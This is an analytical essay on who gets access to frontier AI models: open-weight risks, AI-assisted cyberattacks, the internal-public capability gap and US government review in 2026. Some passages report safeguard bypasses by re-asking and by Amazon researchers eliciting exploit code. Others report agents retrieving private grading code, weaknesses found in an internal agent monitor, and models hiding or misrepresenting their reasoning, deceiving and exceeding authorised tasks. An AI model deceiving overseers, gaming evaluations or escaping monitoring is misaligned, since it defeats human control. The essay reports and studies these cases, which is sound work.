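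This case is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, but it doesn't show how often they do, or that publishing the most capable models would make defenders safer overall. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job even though it was several months behind the frontier.

The main argument against open weights, which Shevlane made in favour of structured access, is that a developer can't withdraw a dangerous ability once people have copies of the model. AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Its testers got round DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again a few times.

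Users can weaken safeguards by accident too. Tse and colleagues describe research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data made a model less safe. A flaw in a popular open-weight model can also spread to thousands of products, and each product's owner has to decide whether to install the fix. For these reasons, Tse and colleagues want developers to apply stricter safety limits to open-weight models than to hosted ones with the same abilities.

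Tse and colleagues also point out that the largest open-weight models need so much computing that mainly well-resourced attackers could misuse them. This reduces the risk from opportunists, but it also weakens the case that openness spreads power, since a clinic that can't afford 64 chips can't run Kimi K3 either. Smaller models are easier for both clinics and criminals to run. Hosting companies make large models available to more people, but then a company is again deciding who may use them.

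Price matters as much to attackers as to defenders. At advertised prices, AISI found that a long attack on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost about 45 times as much. V4-Pro did much worse on The Last Ones, so it is not a full substitute, but an attacker who wants to try simple tricks on thousands of companies may prefer it.

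These considerations suggest different policies for different abilities. Publishing a model that is no more dangerous than the open-weight models people already have spreads its benefits and adds little risk. If a model can do something new and dangerous, the developer should keep the weights private at least until it knows how quickly defenders can respond, because it can still publish them later. This works only if someone other than the developer can check what the model can do. Otherwise the developer could call any profitable ability dangerous and keep it for paying customers.

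### What attackers have used so far

For most of 2026, AI seemed to help defenders more visibly than attackers. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates in September, and that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than 1,000 flaws in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not observed a matching increase in exploitation.

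Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which described a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers were using agentic frameworks, software that directs AI models through an attack. Security testers had originally designed these frameworks for their own work. The most prominent was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to these frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

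Some attackers got around restrictions by using open-weight models, which no company can withdraw. Others bought access to hosted models from illegal resellers, so checking a customer's identity doesn't help much if the customer then sells the account. Better security and monitoring could reduce resale but wouldn't affect open models people have already downloaded.

The attacks were unsophisticated. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. AI let them search faster and more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and keep going cheaply. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy for defenders to spot, although future tools may be stealthier.

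This falls far short of what GPT-6.2 Astra did to Zero Energy. Restriction may have kept the strongest abilities away from these attackers, or the attackers may not have needed them because so many organisations had left easy openings. If attacks that exploit new flaws rise sharply soon after an open-weight model reaches the level of GPT-6 Astra, restriction had probably been holding such attacks back.

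Earlier access to a frontier model would not automatically protect the organisations still waiting for it. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He said ideas for autonomous defences were not mature enough to rely on, and that such a defence could mistakenly shut down the systems it was meant to protect. But the NCSC said that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. A hospital that can't get Mythos can still install updates, delete forgotten passwords and close unused connections, which would have prevented most of the damage from the attacks of autumn 2026.

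## The gap between internal and public models

An AI developer's staff usually get a new model before the public does. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a company uses internally and the best one it offers the public. People also measure the gap in time, by how many weeks or months pass before the public gets a model as good as the one staff already have.

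The gap shrinks when a company releases its best model and grows again when staff start using the next one. It also varies by task. Once a new Fable comes out, the public is hardly behind for most office work, but the gap stays wide for security researchers whose requests Fable passes to an older model.

### Measuring a lead in time and in capability

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update, puts the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

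If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months multiplies capability by:

2^(L/D)

| Lead | If capability doubles every 7 months | If capability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.10 times | 1.19 times |
| 3 months | 1.35 times | 1.68 times |
| 6 months | 1.81 times | 2.83 times |

A company that always releases its models after a three-month delay gets further ahead of the public in capability as progress speeds up. If its lead in capability instead stays at 1.35 times while the doubling time falls from seven months to four, its lead in time shrinks from three months to 1.7.

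Neither number measures how useful the extra capability is. A model that can handle tasks 1.35 times as long may be no better at writing emails but just good enough to finish a piece of research that the previous model could not.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on the gap comes from an investigation into whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work inside the company, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave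 it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many tests into one scale. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic tuned its models to the tests less than its competitors did.

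The unreleased models affected this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos. He thinks the internal models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if progress afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before. Both interpretations include some acceleration, which outsiders who saw only Anthropic's public models could easily have missed.

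METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human direction.

Readers can examine the chart behind the 1.9 figure, but they cannot check the 80 percent. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR reports that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. According to Bot Mutiny, partway through the review Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities.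 METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

The redactions matter because Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. In its public August report, Anthropic said its speed-up had not reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it put the central estimate just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

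METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could defend its public wording, since its private estimate of 1.97 is less than two. But a reader of the public report would have thought the company was further from its own limit than that estimate implied.

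### How far behind the public has been

METR's chart plots internal and public models on the same scale, so readers can also use it to estimate the gap. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compares Anthropic's best internal and best public model on each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal model was ahead by about 5 index points on average, or 5.4 after accounting for the weeks when Fable 5 was offline. Another variant of the calculation gives 4.5.

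To convert points into time, one needs to know how fast the scores were rising. dprkay uses a trend of 29 points a year, which makes 5 points worth about two months:

5/29 × 12 ≈ 2.1 months

If scores had still been rising at the older pace, 1.9 times slower, the same 5 points would have represented almost four months.

Brinton's average probably overstates the usual gap, because the period he chose begins just as staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, an unusually large advance. But the chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so the calculation leaves out any time when only a small team had it. Anthropic may also have had better models that do not appear on the chart.

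Some gaps in the same data are much smaller. Two of the internal models became available on the same dates as public ones, and dprkay takes them to be versions of the same underlying models. The internal versions were ahead by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or three weeks of progress.

| Comparison at Anthropic in 2026 | Lead in index points | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models that share a date with a public one (dprkay) | 1.6 to 1.7 | 3 weeks |
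| Daily average, late February to late September (Brinton) | 4.5 to 5.4 | About 2 months, at dprkay's trend |
| From first internal use of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5 | Not calculated | 15 weeks |

Anthropic's lag has ranged from a few weeks to about three and a half months. This gives little support to the idea that the company has long had something vastly more powerful than what it sells. But the tests behind the index are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right, and a saturated test can't show how far ahead the best model is. There is also no comparable chart for OpenAI, Google or Meta.

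The internal lead also adds to how far behind everyone else is. In December, Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the best public model. If the developers' staff were two months ahead of the public, that open-weight model was roughly five months behind the best models in use anywhere.

### What going first is worth

Thibault Sottiaux, the head of OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote on 5 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had probably been the company's "biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". OpenAI had begun releasing the model two days earlier. Sottiaux said productivity had risen so much that his team moved some plans forward six months and would ship them at the company's autumn developer conference instead of in mid-2027. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the post and describes the leading developers as "living in the future".

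Sottiaux had a product to promote, and moving some plans forward by six months is different from doing all work six months faster. But companies don't usually advertise that they kept their best tool from customers while using it to get ahead of competitors, some of whom are also customers.

Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion but are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts the code written per employee and marks the date staff got Mythos Preview separately from its release date. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day as before. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

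Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning starts from the fact that models improve through more training computation and through better algorithms. Suppose each used to account for half of the progress and only the algorithms have sped up. For total progress to double, algorithmic progress would have to triple:

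½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Because the size of the speed-up is uncertain, Cotra assumes that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps tenfold because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a boost of about twelvefold from their internal models.

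These numbers reflect the value of AI more than the value of the gap. A company that could use only public models would also get a large boost. Anthropic's gain from using its models first is the difference between its boost and that company's, and nobody has published an estimate of it. Even with identical models, developers' staff would have an advantage because they can run them far more than most customers can afford to.

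Going first could be worth much more if the advantage compounds. A better internal model helps staff build the next one sooner, and that model helps them build the one after it. People call the extreme version of this recursive self-improvement. A two-month lead might then grow even if the company withholds each model for no longer than before.

### Why the gap may widen

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) also expects companies to withhold their models for longer. He explains that a public release takes a lot of work that contributes nothing to AI research. Staff have to build safeguards, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, deal with lawyers and train the model for tasks such as designing slides. A company racing to build much more capable AI may prefer to keep its staff on that goal. Patel also thinks releases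 could become more unpopular as models start to replace office workers, which would give companies another reason to withhold new ones.

Companies also have a financial reason to release their better models. Anthropic has tens of billions of dollars of computing bills due within a year and can't pay them without customers, who could move to a competitor with a better public model. Patel responds that a company would earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more of its current models. He may be right, but the company has to survive until then, so his prediction depends partly on how long investors are willing to fund it.

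Safety concerns may widen the gap sooner than commercial ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Researchers used to check a model by reading the reasoning it wrote before acting. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Some staff think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

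The sources' description of internal models as "far more powerful" is hard to reconcile with a two-month gap. They may have been describing models newer than any on METR's chart, which Brinton's calculation follows only to September, or abilities that the index measures poorly. The sources were also anonymous, and alarmed people may be more willing to talk to a reporter.

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the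 public waited about a month longer than planned for a new flagship.

Anthropic's pause has no end date. Amodei announced at the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the company had stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. If Anthropic's internal models kept improving at 29 points a year, every month of the pause would add 2.4 points to the gap, and two months would roughly double Brinton's average. Amodei also delayed the main training of the next model by at least six weeks, to January, which should slow internal progress too. Smaller-scale research continues.

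Even if the gap were permanent, the public might still get some benefit. Mills reports that some people favour keeping the most capable models inside the companies and offering outsiders products built on them, for example in science and mathematics.

### If a model is too dangerous for the public, is it safe to use inside?

A company that withholds a dangerous model from the public often keeps using it internally. Patel and Brinton both think public release should come first. Brinton wants companies to use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Patel wants a law barring companies from using a model to help build its successor until the public has used the model for at least 90 days.

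Patel does not want companies to release everything as soon as they finish training it. They could take as long as they needed to add safeguards, and the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research. Under his rule, Anthropic could use Mythos to develop new models only if Fable had also been available to the public. His case rests on three premises:

1. Letting a model build its successor is at least as dangerous as letting the public use it.
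2. Any problem a company must solve before releasing a model is one it must also solve before trusting the model to build a successor.
3. Requiring public release would do more good than harm.

The first two premises imply that a model unfit for release is also unfit to do AI research. Patel compares the current practice to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park, then leaving it at home with a baby. He combines that conclusion with the third premise to reach his 90-day rule.

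Events in 2026 offer some support for the first premise. Unreleased models were behind several of the year's worst incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that five of its agents ran commands on the company's research computers and retrieved private grading code during a test of hacking ability on 19 July. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its live systems. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say in Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, that companies have often not applied safeguards to models they use internally.

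Such incidents show that internal use can cause harm outside the company, but not that it is always more dangerous than public use. The worst results of public misuse, such as an engineered pandemic, could also be catastrophic. Comparing the two risks requires estimating how likely a model is to pursue aims of its own, and researchers disagree widely about that.

The second premise is weaker, because misuse by outsiders and loss of control inside are different risks. A model that does exactly what its user asks would be dangerous to release, since a terrorist could ask it for help making a weapon, but a company could safely let trusted researchers use it to improve training code. The company can vet a few thousand employees and keep records of all their work, which it can't do for hundreds of millions of strangers, some of whom will spend weeks looking for a way around the filters.

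Patel replies that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of AI agents sabotaging the next model's training. Sabotage is probably harder to spot. But a developer may be able to check its own research much more closely than every customer conversation, so failing to catch bioweapon help doesn't prove that its monitors would miss sabotage.

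Whether Patel's conclusion holds for a model therefore depends on why the company is withholding it. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short because it deceived its users and went beyond its instructions, and a model that does this is a poor choice for building a successor, whoever is supervising it. Anthropic, by contrast, said it paused because its filters against misuse were not good enough. Those filters would do little to protect Anthropic from a model that was working against it, so their weakness is not in itself a reason to stop using the model internally.

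Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. A spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility included its own use of models. The statement undermines any claim that withholding a model deals with the danger, but it doesn't settle whether companies should have to release a model in order to use it internally.

### Waiting with or without a release

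Patel presented his rule as an amendment to a proposal from Amodei. As Patel describes it, Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period before a company may use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. The wait would last 60 to 90 days at first and could become much longer. Anthropic is trying a voluntary version that lasts 14 days. Under Amodei's plan, a company could spend the time testing the model, then use it for research indefinitely without releasing it. Patel's rule would prevent that, because the public would already have access to any model used for this research.

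Patel thinks public use would help developers find and correct alignment problems, show governments how fast AI was advancing, and keep the leading company from pulling too far ahead. The second and third benefits seem likely, since people can respond only to abilities they know about. The first is less certain because Patel suggests letting the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, in which case 90 days of public use would reveal nothing about how the model behaves when it does that research. The public version would also have filters that the internal one might lack. Outside researchers could still discover a general tendency to lie, which would be a good reason not to let the model work on its successor.

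A release could also help competitors catch up. They could train on the model's answers or use it to do ordinary programming faster, even if it refused to do AI research. A developer that isn't bound by the rule could use its own equivalent model straight away. For a rough estimate of how much of its head start a company might lose, suppose that staff get a model 63 days before its release, as a gap of 5 points implies, and that an open-weight developer outside the law matches it 93 days after release.

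| Rule | When the company can start using the model to build a successor | Head start over the open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| No waiting period | 63 days before release | 156 days |
| Anthropic's voluntary 14 days | 49 days before release | 142 days |
| Amodei's proposal, 60 days | 3 days before release | 96 days |
| Amodei's proposal, 90 days | 27 days after release | 66 days |
| Patel's proposal | 90 days after release | 3 days |

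On these assumptions, Patel's rule would remove almost the whole head start. The company would still have more computing power, and possibly a better model in testing, so it might stay ahead. Brinton thinks such a rule would let the US keep its lead over China. But the table shows why Patel wants the rule to cover the entire industry. If Chinese developers were exempt, American companies would have a strong reason to oppose it that governments would take seriously.

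Either proposal would also need a definition of a new model. Developers save many versions during training, and some of the internal models on METR's chart may differ from public ones by only a few weeks of work. If every saved version started a new 90-day period, companies could hardly use AI in their research. If only a completely new training run counted, a company could keep improving an old model for months and avoid the wait.

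An alternative is to regulate internal use directly. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued for this in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), before most of these events. It warned that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that built them, where hardly any rules applied. A misaligned model could influence the development of its successors, or a small group could use a model to gain power, without anyone outside the company knowing. The report compared AI with other hazardous industries, in which regulators oversee dangerous work on a company's premises as well as the products it sells.

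Apollo recommended that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use, test for models that hide their aims, and decide in advance which people and AI systems may use a model and for what. These measures address loss of control without giving criminals or competitors access to the model. But they would not narrow the gap, and a company could quietly ignore its own policy under pressure from a rival. Apollo therefore also wanted companies to share important information about internal deployment with governments. A government would need at least that information to enforce a waiting period, because it can't start the period until it knows the model exists.

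## When governments decide who gets a model

US officials were testing some unreleased models long before 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. But the companies still decided when to release a model and who could use it. In June 2026, the government began to take part in those decisions.

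### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

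The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. Under the order, the government could have access for up to 30 days before the developer gave the model to those partners. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* instead describes the 30 days as coming before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public gets it.

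An executive order instructs the president's own agencies, and this one disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a hospital that officials leave off the list of partners can't sue under it. But Trump did tell the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, after company programmes had mostly left such organisations waiting.

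### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

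Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later learned that the concern stemmed from a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

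Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the withdrawal took away nothing that attackers using this technique couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and its tests couldn't rule out a worse, unreported technique. But the government had no published standard for how serious a flaw must be to justify withdrawing a model, so outsiders had nothing to judge the decision against.

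On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

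According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department had sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence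 services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that these powers cover typing a question into a model. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or code. The law firm Mayer Brown says companies have relied on three opinions the department issued between 2009 and 2014 to treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

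The government's best reply is that access gives away some of the technology, because foreign companies can distil the model. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the US as an export. This is a good argument about what the rules mean now, but a weaker one about what they should be, because distillation may give away more of a model's value than reverse engineering does of a program's.

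The scope of the letter is harder to defend. The military intelligence rule applies to listed countries, but Lutnick's restriction covered Canadians as well as Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the department factual grounds to worry about foreign spies, but says it is unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Such a case is harder to win because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the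 decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A single department was therefore able to take a model away from users worldwide without a court ruling on whether it had that power.

### GPT-5.6 and its first 20 customers

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI, without a legal order, to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

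The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI said publicly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that their participation had been "shared with the government", but Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer. OpenAI assessed the model as below the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The company objected to making such a process permanent but complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release.

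During the preview, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in an interview covered by Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

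Shortly before the release, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed. A White House official disputed this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July.

The government's role in later releases is less clear. Anthropic worked with officials on who could use Mythos 5.1. Since then, Anthropic has put a newer flagship, Fable 5.2, on general sale, and OpenAI has done the same with GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers can't tell whether officials asked for changes or delays to any of these models, because the government has not published the rules for its reviews.

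### Licensing in practice

In August, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued that the review was voluntary "in name only". On this view, the administration was setting the standards for new models and deciding who got them early and when the public could have them, without explicit authority from Congress. After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat a government request as optional. The article's author, Adam Conner, used the same description in Lawfare in October. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached a similar conclusion on 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

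Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it acts, has to meet conditions, and faces a penalty if it acts without permission. The June order contains none of these requirements. But by July, OpenAI was waiting for officials before it released a model, Anthropic had accepted conditions covering future models, and Lutnick had kept the power to restrict Anthropic again. These arrangements are close enough to licensing for a company planning a release to act as if it needed a licence.

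The White House could still be right that companies are free to refuse. The best test would be for a developer to release a covered model despite officials' objections. If the government did nothing, the review would be voluntary in practice as well as in law. No developer is known to have tried this, and since June each has had a good reason to wait for another to try first.

### The dispute over the secret framework

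Two days after its 1 August deadline, the administration confirmed that it had finished the framework on time but refused to describe the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the companies agreed to the arrangement. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information.

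The public knows about the framework mainly through leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), it covers closed models, but not open ones, with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models are covered, who has seen the framework and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

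In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that unaccountable governance of such an important technology would be "inconsistent with democratic values". Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that the coalition also argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers. A company that has read the rules can plan its testing and release date around them, while one that hasn't may not know whether its next model is covered. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports concern that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it.

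The argument is strongest for a newcomer about to build its first closed frontier model. Most small companies aren't close to that, so for now the review mainly burdens the large companies that have read the rules. Developers of open models may even gain from being exempt, but they can't plan on the exemption because they haven't seen its terms.

The government has a reason to keep its hacking tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass any tests it published. But the order classifies only the tests. The government could publish the steps of a review, the time limits and the grounds for restricting a model without revealing them.

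### Are governments fairer gatekeepers than companies?

No matter who controls access to a model, the people affected can reasonably ask for known criteria, reasons for refusals, a way to appeal, equal treatment, and a way to hold the decision-maker accountable. Neither the companies' vetting programmes nor the US government's actions in 2026 met all of these standards.

| Test | Anthropic and OpenAI | US government |
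|---|---|---|
| Known criteria | They publish the main requirements for each tier, but not every check | It uses a classified threshold and an unpublished framework |
| Reasons | OpenAI's support staff can't reveal the checks behind a refusal | Its letter to Anthropic gave no specific details |
| Appeal | Applicants can try again, but the same company decides | Companies and customers can sue, but export law limits court review |
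| Equal treatment | Several early Glasswing partners had financial ties to Anthropic | Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request; open models are exempt |
| Accountability to those excluded | Customers can move to a competitor | Americans can vote and lobby Congress; foreigners can't vote |

The companies were more open than the government about how to qualify for access. Anthropic publishes its requirements for Red Team Access, but a security firm can't look up how to become one of the government's trusted partners. An applicant rejected by one company can also try a competitor, whereas the government can restrict several companies at once. From 26 to 30 June, the public could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6.

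There are still good reasons to give the government the final say. It doesn't earn money from selling access, and it can apply one rule to every American developer. Its intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are trying to misuse a model and which power companies they are targeting. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's directors. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is transparent, fair and set out in law.

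Some supporters of government review thought the June order was too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, praised its basic structure but wanted the review to be mandatory. Matthew Ferren, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, called it a good start that needed stronger policy behind it. A mandatory review could be fairer than a voluntary one, because Congress would have to write down what companies must do and what happens if they don't. The argument that elected officials should decide is also much stronger for a public law than for an arrangement that voters aren't allowed to read.

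Critics worry most about favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while keeping it from the Democrats, or delaying one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The secrecy around the framework would make such favouritism hard to discover.

The administration could also use the threat of a delay to get something else from a company. It was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when Lutnick sent his letter, because the Defense Department wanted to designate the company a "supply chain risk". According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it was hard to tell whether the withdrawal was about safety or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that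 officials' concern about hacking extended beyond Anthropic. Those restrictions don't rule out a political motive for treating Anthropic more harshly, though even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against the company may have been legitimate.

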